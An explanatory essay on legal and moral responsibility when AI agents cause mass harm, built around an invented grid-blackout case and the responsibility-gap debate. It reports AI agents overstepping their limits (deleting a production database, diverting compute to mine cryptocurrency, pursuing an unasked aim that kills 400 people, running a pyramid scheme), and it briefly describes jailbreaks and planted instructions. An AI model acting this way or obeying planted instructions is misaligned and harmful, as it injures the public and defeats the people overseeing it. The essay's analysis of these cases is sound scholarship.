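# Assigning responsibility when an AI agent causes mass harm

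## Kinds of responsibility, the people in the chain, and an example

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, with little supervision. Businesses use agents to write software, deal with customers and buy goods. When an agent causes harm, responsibility could fall on the person who gave it the task, a person who bypassed its safeguards, the organisation that deployed it, the company that trained the model it runs on, the agent itself, or nobody.

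IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and another agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Mass harm is much larger, ranging from a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage to the devastation of civilisation. The law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 uses a similar threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion of property damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Lawyers have little precedent even for the smaller cases. In 2026, Solicitors Journal could find no court decision directly about an AI agent. In older disputes over trading algorithms and ticket machines, judges focused on the person or company behind the machine.

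The answer also matters before any harm occurs, because the threat of prison or ruinous damages restrains only people who expect to face them. This point is especially important under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology will very likely devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. His argument assumes that something restrains most of the people who could cause mass harm, though he does not think deterrence is enough to prevent the devastation.

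### Five ways of being responsible

The word "responsible" covers several relations between a person and a harm. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart classified them in 1967, and many writers on AI still use his list. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) keeps four of his senses: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. Legal liability can be criminal or civil, so there are five kinds of responsibility in total.

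Suppose a bakery's delivery driver reads a friend's text message at the wheel, runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. The driver and the friend are both causally responsible in Porter and colleagues' sense, which requires only that someone was a cause, however minor. To be morally to blame on their account, a person must also have been able to act otherwise, been in a position to foresee the result, and fallen short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another. The driver meets all of these conditions, but the friend, who did not know the driver was on the road, does not.

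Criminal guilt is between the driver and the state. A prosecutor generally has to prove a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, and a court can then punish the driver. Civil liability concerns who pays the cyclist, and that can include the bakery. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it trained them well and did nothing wrong itself. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, points out that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. Porter and colleagues list causation as a condition of liability, but the two positions are consistent if the wrong that caused the harm can be someone else's.

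Role-responsibility covers the duties a person has before any harm occurs. The bakery's manager has a duty to keep drivers off their phones, even on days when nothing goes wrong.

If the driver had instead suffered a first seizure without warning, the van would still have broken the cyclist's leg, but nobody would be to blame, there would be no crime, and a claim for carelessness would probably fail too. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that blame and liability rest on something simpler, the ability to give an account of oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. If one person shoves a second, who topples onto a third, the second usually has nothing to explain, because the shove moved them as it would have moved an object. The same is true of the driver during the seizure.

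Porter and colleagues assume that an AI agent is always in that position, though this is disputed. In their scheme, an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but it cannot have duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act differently. It also cannot be liable, because no legal system recognises it as a person.

The five kinds of responsibility did not all fall on the same party after an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Porter and colleagues point to engineering failures and a poor safety culture at the company, as well as the safety driver's negligence. Prosecutors nevertheless found no basis for charging the company, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers. They charged the safety driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device and pleaded guilty to endangerment.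 Lawyers call a person in that position a "liability sink" because the nearest human, often the easiest to pursue, absorbs the liability for a system that many others built.

### The ladder of fault

Whether causing harm is a crime depends largely on what the person knew and wanted. Lawyers rank these states of mind from most to least blameworthy, with strict liability at the bottom because it doesn't require fault.

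| Rung | What it takes | The delivery van |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Causing the harm is the person's conscious aim | The driver steers at the cyclist |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that the harm will follow | The driver ploughs through a packed crossing to save time, sure of hitting someone |
| Recklessness | The person knowingly takes an unjustified risk | The driver knows that the brakes are failing and sets off anyway |
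| Negligence | The person fails to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not they saw the risk | The driver never thinks to have the brakes checked |
| Strict liability | No fault is needed | The brakes fail through a hidden factory defect, and the manufacturer pays |

The upper rungs follow the *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have used in writing their criminal statutes. Under the Code, proof of a higher rung always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute names no state of mind, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. If a statute does punish negligence, the prosecutor must show a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, which is more than a civil claimant has to show. A civil negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind that the duty was meant to guard against.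 Someone who causes a catastrophe through ordinary carelessness may therefore owe enormous damages without having committed a crime.

Recklessness differs from negligence in requiring awareness of the risk, and two American cases show how important that awareness can be. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. She had been warned repeatedly and knew that she could not hold them. After they killed a neighbour, a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. On appeal, the California Supreme Court held that the charge required awareness that her conduct endangered another person's life. By contrast, a jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people, although prosecutors had argued that its executives knew of the flaw and put savings first.

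Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact still counts as knowing it if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is not. Liability for assisting another person's crime is harder to establish. According to Just Security, the person assisting must intend the crime to succeed, so providing a service while knowing that some customers abuse it is usually not enough.

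Strict liability belongs mainly to civil law. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a reservoir burst and flooded a neighbouring mine. Under the resulting rule, a landowner must pay for damage caused by the escape of something dangerous, even if the landowner took every care. In criminal law, the *Model Penal Code* largely limits punishment without fault to minor violations and to offences where a legislature has plainly chosen it.

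### Would it have happened anyway, and could anyone have seen it coming?

Fault makes someone liable for a harm only if it is connected to that harm. Courts in the English-speaking world usually test this connection in two stages, which Michael Moore describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*.

Courts first apply the but-for test, asking whether the victim would have suffered the harm if the defendant had not acted. The test works well unless there are two sufficient causes. If two people separately light fires and either fire would have burned the house down, each can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway, but courts hold both liable. Porter and colleagues prefer a test that handles such cases directly, under which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. More commonly, several people's acts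 were each needed and none would have been enough alone. A court can then hold each of them liable for the whole loss.

The next stage, which lawyers call proximate cause, has no agreed definition. The formulation that matters most for AI agents is foreseeability. In general, the type of harm must be foreseeable, but the precise way it came about need not be. The distinction between the two can be subtle. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may never have imagined theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might lose people money. Some members of the Singapore working group went further and suggested that, since everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, the unpredictability is itself foreseeable. If nobody could have foreseen the type of harm, there may be nobody liable. This is one form of what philosophers call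 a responsibility gap, where harm seems to call for someone to answer for it but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

A later act, called an intervening cause, can also relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability, but usually only if it was unforeseeable. Under Moore's rule, the later actor must be a responsible agent, which excludes young children and the insane. The later actor must also act voluntarily, without coercion and for motives the earlier wrongdoer did not supply, and must be seriously culpable, which requires more than negligence. Moore's rule is about human beings, and it is not obvious that an AI agent's decision could relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability in this way.

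### Who is who

IMDA lists seven kinds of party involved with an AI agent, including the firms that supply its tools and the platforms others use to build it, though most disputes concern fewer of them.

The developer is the organisation that trained and released the model the agent runs on. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent into service and decides what it may access and how closely anyone monitors it. The user gives the agent its task. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls the deployer an "operator".

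Another person in the chain is whoever defeats the safeguards. They might use a jailbreak, an input or change that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. They might also plant instructions by hiding commands in an email or web page that the agent will read while working. Anthropic wants Claude to treat such commands as information, not as instructions it has to follow. Planted instructions work when a model fails to make this distinction, and the person who wrote them may have had no dealings with the user or the deployer.

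One party can hold several of these roles. A programmer who builds an agent for personal use is both deployer and user. A developer that sells its own agent to the public may also be the deployer, and a user who jailbreaks the model is also the party who defeated its safeguards. According to Anthropic's document, an Anthropic employee who writes instructions for Claude as a customer would is also acting as an operator.

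### The blackout

In this invented example, a company that operates a regional electricity grid (the deployer) puts an AI agent to work in its control centre. Another company (the developer) made the underlying model, and an employee of the grid company (the user) gives the agent its tasks. During a heat wave, the agent's actions cut off power across the region for ten days, and 400 people die.

In version A, the employee asked for the blackout. The agent did as it was told.

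In version B, the employee asked the agent only to lower the company's costs, and the agent chose a method that brought down the grid.

In version C, the model's safeguards would have prevented the blackout, but somebody defeated them. That person might be the employee or a stranger.

In version D, the employee set an ordinary task and nobody interfered with the safeguards. The agent caused the blackout in pursuit of an aim that nobody had given it.

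Versions B and D both involve a misaligned goal, meaning an aim, or a way of pursuing one, that neither the developer, the deployer nor the user wanted. In B the employee gave the agent its aim and only the agent's method was unwanted, while in D the aim itself was unwanted.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people in Britain and the United States one of three short accounts of an AI system that hacked bank accounts. The three accounts were close to versions A, B and D. Participants rated the blame due to the user and to the AI from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had asked only for money, the averages were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. They were almost the same, at 49 and 73, when the AI had decided by itself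 to seek power and stolen the money to get it.

In both stories where the AI chose the method, participants put most of the blame on the AI, the only party that no court can fine or imprison. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a strong cause too, and as a result they attributed less to the user but no less to the AI. However, a written vignette about theft differs greatly from a trial over 400 deaths, and the ratings describe intuitions, which legal rules need not follow.

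## The responsibility gap: the argument and the replies

Philosophers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether any human deserves blame when a machine itself selected the harmful action. Andreas Matthias gave the problem its usual name in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible, and that society could avoid this only by giving up such machines, which he thought unrealistic.

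### Matthias's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and had control, meaning that they could choose freely among real alternatives.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can neither predict nor control the particular things it does.
3. The machine cannot answer for itself.

If all three are true, some harms have nobody responsible for them.

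The first premise fits the way people already deal with machines. Someone who uses a machine as the manual directs accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias applies this even to candles, where common knowledge takes the place of a manual. The person who lit a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to the house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because nobody lighting a candle could have planned for that.

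Sometimes this arrangement leaves nobody responsible, and Matthias accepts that. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

Matthias supports the second premise with a version of the Mars vehicle that learns. It stores an image of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose a route. When it falls into a hole, the operator can point out that no human command sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the fatal decision depended on experience the vehicle gathered on Mars. Matthias's other examples include a lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive stranded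 on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but not what the lift will do on a given morning.

Matthias describes programmers gradually losing control. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect every instruction. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its maker has to test it to find out what it does. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works. An agent also acts out of its maker's sight and may work too fast for anyone to supervise. Unlike the lift in Matthias's example, most of today's AI agents do not keep changing their weights while in use. But they run on very large neural networks, and developers still depend heavily on testing to learn how they behave.

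Version D of the blackout looks like the case he had in mind, since nobody could have predicted that the agent would cut the power that week.

The argument is weakest on how much prediction responsibility requires. Matthias considers the reply that makers have statistical knowledge, for example that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. He rejects it because a statistic does not rule out errors. But recklessness and negligence often involve this kind of knowledge. A person who fires a gun into a crowd is responsible for the deaths even though they cannot predict who will die. A grid company might know that one agent in a thousand does something drastic without knowing which one or when, and that would be reason enough not to let any of them control the switches. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without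 warning buyers of the dangers, but he calls this a different point. With a machine that can black out a region, the decision to sell or install it may be the most important one anyone makes.

Matthias hardly defends the third premise. He sets aside whether machines are really intelligent and treats the gap as a problem about the humans around them.

### Autonomous weapons and the wish to punish

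Sparrow (2007) supplied the missing defence in *Killer Robots*, in an argument about war. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, and Sparrow asks who could be tried instead.

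Sparrow thinks it is fair to blame the programmers only if they were careless. If they warned the military that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever deployed it accepted that risk. And if the machine really makes its own decisions, blaming the programmers is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who ordered the mission is a more natural choice, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell does not choose its target, and Sparrow argues that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for those choices.

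Sparrow argues that locking up or destroying the machine would punish it only if it could suffer in a way that might move people to sympathy, and he doubts that any machine will be able to. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to deserve punishment. Because he believes that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

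Sparrow also concedes a point that weakens Matthias's case. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can reliably predict its behaviour, it may be similar enough to artillery for the officer to remain responsible. By the same reasoning, the agent's unpredictability would not by itself clear the grid company of responsibility for the blackout. For that, the agent would have to have chosen the blackout for itself in some stronger sense, which Sparrow leaves open. Whether the agent in version D could do so is a separate question about the agent.

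In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher distinguishes compensating victims from punishing someone. He considers compensation easier, because strict liability, vicarious liability or a public insurance fund can provide it even when nobody could have foreseen the harm. People who suffer harm also look for someone who deserves punishment, and robots will cause more harm as they do more. A robot lacks the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment, and its makers will often not deserve it either, since Danaher thinks deserving it requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. The result is a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody but nobody deserves it.

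Danaher supports the psychological part of this argument with evidence that every human society punishes and that people in experiments will punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. He also cites the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, who found that people tend to set punishments by how blameworthy the offender was, even when they claim to care more about deterrence.

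Building any machine that can act so independently and do so much damage may be reckless. Danaher replies that nobody blames the makers of other useful devices simply for building them, and that blaming a machine's makers would be unfair if they could not reasonably have expected its behaviour. What they could have expected depends on what was known when they built it, and developers can reasonably foresee more once other agents have misbehaved. Danaher also considers making senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. As a warning, he cites the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of the crimes.

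Danaher accepts that nobody who deserves punishment escapes it here, so someone who believes in punishing only the deserving might see no gap. The gap he describes is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, and he fears that it will lead to scapegoating and a loss of trust in the courts. After version D, hundreds of bereaved families would want somebody put on trial. The employee who typed the last instruction would be an easy target, much as the safety driver was in Tempe.

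### Blame for earlier choices

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that writers on the responsibility gap overlook indirect blame. In their example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still to blame for having driven. The blame can also fall on someone other than the driver, such as a person who sabotaged the car and was miles away when it crashed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the designers, manufacturers and regulators of an AI system its "enablers". If a self-driving car kills somebody because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are indirectly to blame.

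This reply addresses much of the blackout example. In version A there was never a gap, because the employee wanted the power to go off. In version C the person who defeated the safeguards made the relevant kind of earlier choice. In version B someone at the grid company gave a cost-cutting agent enough access to shut down a region, and may have done so without testing it properly. People also can't escape blame by arranging for a machine to do the harm, because making that arrangement is blameworthy.

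Version D is harder, because tracing blame backwards works only if it reaches a moment when someone knew, or should have known, enough to act differently. The developer had such a moment if it saw its models pursue aims of their own in tests, but may not have had one if careful testing showed nothing of the kind. The grid company has less of an excuse, because a blackout is an obvious risk of any malfunction in a grid's control centre, and the company did not need to foresee the agent's strange aim to anticipate it.

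Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, they reason, there is a reason to blame someone, and there cannot be a reason to do something impossible. They conclude that either someone can be blamed, or blame was never fitting and the harm was an accident.

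The argument succeeds against that definition but not against a more modest one, in which a harm only *seems* to call for someone to answer for it when nobody meets the conditions. That definition contains no contradiction. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain the impression by saying that people imagine a human adult doing what the machine did, as Sparrow does with his pilot, when a young child would be a better comparison. Nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler breaks something. However, if a toddler burned down a house, most people would ask who had left the matches out, so the comparison still raises the question of the enablers' responsibility.

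### A gap in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would replace the problem of the responsibility gap with a problem of control. They define moral control as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A system has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. How much it ought to have depends on the danger to others, and a control gap exists when that danger is morally unacceptable. The enablers have a duty to close the gap, and they are at fault for leaving it open even if no accident happens.

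They describe four ways to close the gap. The enablers can turn the system into a genuine moral agent, give human operators enough understanding and influence to correct it, add technical barriers, or restrict where and how it operates. For the grid company, this might mean requiring a second engineer to approve any order that cuts off customers, limiting how many districts the agent can disconnect, installing backup generators in hospitals, or keeping agents out of control rooms. A physical limit on the switches would have helped in all four versions of the case, because it works regardless of who or what initiated the blackout.

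That is a practical advantage over arguing about blame after 400 people have died, but a hard case remains. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a control gap in an artificial agent will be due to a failure by its enablers, who are in principle to blame for it. They also say that people are to blame only if they knew or should have known what was wrong, yet an agent could be far too dangerous to use without anyone having had a way to find out. They might reply that this risk was acceptable, since they hold that a blameless accident falls within acceptable risk however tragic it is. Their example is a careful, sober driver dazzled by the sun. That reply is harder to accept for a hidden defect that can black out a region, because ignorance of a danger may excuse the people who created it without making the danger acceptable. So Matthias's gap remains, but in a much narrower form.

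### Many hands

Long before they had AI, companies, armies and governments caused disasters for which no individual seemed responsible. Da Silva (2024) notes in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, that many of the best-known examples of such gaps are large human-caused disasters. In one version, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, so many people contribute to a result that it is very hard to trace responsibility fairly to any of them.

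*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap always reduces to an older problem, and that the problem it reduces to depends on what sort of agent an AI system is. An earlier abstract, *Uncovering the Gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2024), gives the steps of the argument. If an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it as a responsible collective agent, the category in which many philosophers put companies. If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, or not a moral agent at all, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands.

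In the blackout, a tester at the developer might have seen an odd result and filed it under the wrong heading. A manager might have shortened the testing by a week, and a buyer at the grid company might have read only the summary of the safety report. An engineer might then have widened the agent's access because it kept getting stuck. None of these lapses seems bad enough to make anyone answer for 400 deaths. Danaher similarly writes that each designer on a large team may deserve only a small share of blame, far out of proportion to the harm.

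One answer is to blame the organisation. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks discuss the philosophers David Copp and Philip Pettit, who argue that a company can be at fault even when none of its members is. A company's procedures can produce a decision that no member directly supports, and on this view the company is responsible for it. The families could then blame the developer, the grid company or both, even if no employee of either did anything very wrong.

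Llorca Albareda accepts that AI gives people new things to answer for, such as enormous databases and the criteria that developers use in training. AI systems are also more numerous and widespread than other technologies.

The reduction works only when there are small faults to add together, since no number of blameless contributions adds up to blame. But hundreds of people would have helped build and install the grid company's agent, and it would be surprising if investigators found no mistakes. The problem of many hands is therefore likely to be more common after an AI disaster than the pure gap Matthias described.

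### Too many people to hold responsible

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the same people, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. By responsibility he means answerability, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it harmed, rather than blame. In his view, people have this duty if they caused or contributed to a harm and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they did nothing wrong.

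Kiener's main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who takes every reasonable precaution but, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, yet it would be callous to tell the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with the driver. Kiener explains this with John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to satisfy remains as a reason to do the next best thing. The driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone. Now that this is impossible, the next best thing includes acknowledging what happened and answering the parents' questions.

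With AI, many people can be in the driver's position at once. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds it up when fog seems to clear. The software's designer, Carol, did not realise that it could mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well on wet roads. Together, the software and the tyres cause a crash that neither would have caused alone, and Carol and Dan both have to answer for it. Adding more people does not reduce anyone's responsibility, although someone who contributed little may have a less pressing duty to answer. If Carol had instead designed a faulty backup system that never came into operation, she would not have to answer for the crash, because her work would not have helped cause it.

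After the blackout, the families could demand answers from the developer's engineers and executives, the grid company's managers, the employee and perhaps the regulator. Kiener presents this as a dilemma, because there are too many people to hold them all responsible in practice, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Kiener is right that people aren't entitled to walk away just because nobody is to blame. But his argument leaves Matthias's conclusion about blame largely intact, since everybody involved in version D might answer fully and honestly and turn out to be blameless. Kiener anticipates this objection. He argues that once a society has a fair practice of answering, those who believe there is a gap must explain why the society also needs blame when the answers reveal no fault. One possible reason is that having to explain oneself deters people much less than the threat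 of prison.

Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have also argued that people can take responsibility voluntarily. In Enoch's view, the lorry driver is not responsible immediately after the accident but can become so by an act of will, and ought to. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing by announcing it. Kiener can now reply that the driver was answerable all along, and that the announcement works as a kind of permission to ask the driver for answers. If the grid company's chief executive came forward after the blackout, the families could direct their questions to them without singling anyone out unfairly.

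Such a declaration would be valuable, but someone has to be willing to make it. After 400 deaths, the people with the most to explain would risk the most by coming forward. A stranger who had defeated the safeguards in version C would have a strong reason to stay hidden. Most serious crimes also require a guilty state of mind, which taking responsibility does not create, so a court could not properly convict a blameless executive of killing 400 people because the executive had offered to take the blame. A company might also find it convenient for a junior employee to volunteer to take responsibility.

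### Four different shortfalls

Matthias discusses moral responsibility and legal liability together, and writers have used the phrase "responsibility gap" for both ever since. Someone who said after the blackout that nobody was responsible could mean any of four things.

| What has gone wrong | How it could happen in the blackout | What could still be done |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is blameworthy | In version D, everyone took proper care and had no reason to expect what the agent did | Strict liability or a public fund could compensate the families |
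| Somebody is blameworthy, but the law does not reach them | The developer's managers brushed aside a worrying test result, but broke no law and owed no legal duty to the victims | Legislators could change the law for future cases |
| The law reaches them, but nobody can identify them or prove their part | In version C, a stranger planted instructions and left no usable trace | Better records could help investigators |
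| A court finds them liable, but they cannot pay | In version C, the culprit is a student with a few thousand dollars | Insurance or a richer defendant could pay |

When an autonomous weapon causes harm, the law can fail to hold someone liable who may deserve blame. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that a commander would usually escape liability for a fully autonomous weapon's actions. Military law holds commanders responsible if they knew or should have known about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. A machine cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires, so there may be no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. A commander who sent out a weapon without caring what it would do might still be seriously at fault.

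Lawyers call the student in the last row judgment-proof, meaning the student has too few assets to pay for the harm they caused. The state can still send the student to prison, so only compensation is missing.

The philosophical argument applies directly only to the first row. Matthias and Sparrow try to show that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, and Danaher relies on a similar claim about who deserves punishment. The stranger who planted the instructions meets all of those conditions and is responsible whether or not Matthias is right. The police would still have to find that person, and settling the philosophical argument would not help them do so. The wish to punish that Danaher describes, however, could go unsatisfied in any of the first three rows.

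Investigators may struggle to tell which row a case belongs in. If records are missing or incomplete, an agent that formed its own aim could look the same as one that followed a stranger's hidden command. A company would have an interest in arguing that nobody could have foreseen the blackout, and the families might be unable to show otherwise.

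## The user who gives the instruction

Investigators of the blackout would probably start with what the employee typed. A user's fault depends mostly on the instruction and on what the user knew when giving it.

### A user who wants the harm

Committing a crime through an AI agent gives the user no new defence. According to Just Security, the user's liability is "essentially unchanged" by the use of AI, just as help from a human accomplice does not reduce the guilt of the main offender. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion about his plan to kill the Queen, and the chatbot replied that this was very wise. Police later caught him in royal grounds with a crossbow. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reports that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but the court still sentenced Chail.

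Unlike a chatbot, an agent can carry out the harmful act itself. In version A of the blackout, the employee could truthfully say they never touched a switch. Criminal lawyers dealt with this argument long before computers existed. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who commits a crime through a person who is not to blame counts as the perpetrator. In the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*, which Krook retells, a husband put poison in an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder even though he had not given the child the apple, while the wife was not guilty because she knew nothing about the poison.

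A mistaken belief can also make someone an innocent agent. In *Cogan and Leak*, a husband led a drunken friend to believe that the wife consented to sex with the friend, though she did not. Only the husband's conviction stood. The legal scholar Glanville Williams compared an innocent agent to a puppet.

The go-betweens in these cases were human, and Krook applies the doctrine mainly to people whom an AI agent hires. A defendant who used an AI agent instead might try to exploit that difference. Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'* describes a possible defence, which is that the human had the guilty state of mind but the machine performed the physical act, so nobody supplied both parts of the crime.

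That defence should fail whatever an AI agent is. If the agent is only a tool, the employee used it to cut the power, much as a poisoner uses poison. If it is an actor that cannot be guilty, it is in a similar position to the wife with the apple. Even if the law someday treated the agent itself as guilty, the employee would still have procured the crime, and English law has allowed courts to punish someone who procures a crime as a principal offender since 1861. Under Moore's rule, the employee also could not call the agent's conduct an intervening cause, because the employee gave the agent its aim.

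The employee in version A is therefore responsible for the blackout. It is harder to say which crime they committed, because they may have wanted the power to go off without wanting anyone to die. An employee who wanted the deaths, or was practically certain of them, could face a murder charge. One who expected a short, embarrassing outage might still have realised that cutting power in a heat wave endangers lives. In California, that awareness could support a charge of second-degree murder, as it did against Marjorie Knoller. The families could also sue, though few employees could pay damages for 400 deaths.

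The agent might also do something worse than the user ordered. Suppose the employee asked for a one-hour outage in one district and the agent blacked out the region. Krook writes that a user generally answers for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possible outcome, like a robber who knows that an accomplice is carrying a knife. He relies on a 1985 precedent that the UK Supreme Court abandoned in *R v Jogee* (2016), when it held that foresight is evidence of intention but cannot replace it. An English user who foresaw the larger blackout but intended neither it nor the deaths might therefore avoid a murder conviction, though they could still be charged with manslaughter.

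### Hired helpers and hidden users

Krook's main concern is that AI agents can hire people through online labour platforms and so commit physical crimes without a robot. On one such site, RentAHuman, an agent offered to pay somebody to meet "my human David" outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. A user planning an attack could have an agent divide the work into errands that look innocent, such as renting a storage unit or buying tickets to a sporting event. In the blackout, the agent might tell a freelance electrician that opening a certain switch was routine maintenance.

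The electrician would be an innocent agent if they believed this, but might not be if they suspected a crime and chose not to ask questions. Krook also imagines several AI agents passing instructions to one another, each hiring its own helpers. He compares this to a terrorist organisation divided into cells, where no cell knows the whole plan.

A user who plans a crime is still responsible when a long chain of agents carries it out, because every agent is following the user's plan. A longer chain makes that plan harder to prove. It also strengthens the defense of a user who asked for something lawful, because each extra agent makes the eventual harm harder to foresee.

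In another of Krook's scenarios, nobody knows who the user is. The user might hide behind a shell company or run a freely available model that requires no account. The user's prompts, which are the best evidence of what the agent was told to do, might then be missing too. The police might be able to identify only the hired helpers, and Krook expects a strong incentive to find some way of holding them responsible.

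### Knowing and not asking

Some users do not want to cause harm but know that their instructions will cause it. Suppose the employee reads a forecast that keeping spending below a fixed limit all week will mean cutting off thousands of homes, then orders the agent to stay below that limit. The employee may regret the consequences, but regret is no defence to a crime that requires only knowledge. According to Just Security, knowledge is what most ordinary American criminal statutes require of the person who commits the offence. The stricter test for accomplices does not apply, because a user who acts through an agent is the main offender. Not wanting the harm is therefore a weaker defence for the user than for a company that merely supplied the software.

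Users can also avoid finding out what an agent is doing. An agent can work for days without reporting back, and many users turn off its requests for approval because they find them annoying. Turning them off does not by itself amount to knowledge of a crime, even under the *Model Penal Code*'s rule about people who avoid confirming what they already suspect. It would matter if the employee had turned them off after seeing a request to disconnect a hospital.

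Recklessness requires only that the employee was aware of an unjustified risk. The evidence of this would probably be earlier warnings, such as a previous incident, a message from the agent or a colleague's complaint.

### A harmless request

In Krook's example of a harmless request, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people to establish a company and hold weekly meetings, and invents a fringe religion to inspire the followers. The user is shocked when they return to the agent. Krook concludes that the user is not guilty because they intended no crime, and that the agent and its developer are not guilty either. The hired helpers are guilty only if they knew what they were part of.

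Krook considers five scenarios with four parties in each, giving 20 possible findings of liability. He counts one clear case of liability, ten that depend on the party's state of mind, and nine in which the party is not liable. These figures exaggerate the gap in liability, because five of the 20 concern the AI agent itself, which Krook treats as beyond the reach of the law in every scenario. A victim also does not need all four parties to be liable, so the pyramid scheme is a real gap only if every human involved escapes liability.

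Krook's conclusion about the user in this scenario also depends on the crime. Fraud generally requires a dishonest state of mind, whereas reckless or grossly negligent killing can be manslaughter. Krook cites an English case describing criminal negligence as showing "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that it amounts to a crime. A harmless request is therefore a better defence for a user whose agent stole money than for one whose agent killed people.

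Civil liability is broader still. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, has described several ways people could be liable for AI harms they did not intend to cause. Its statement does not bind courts.

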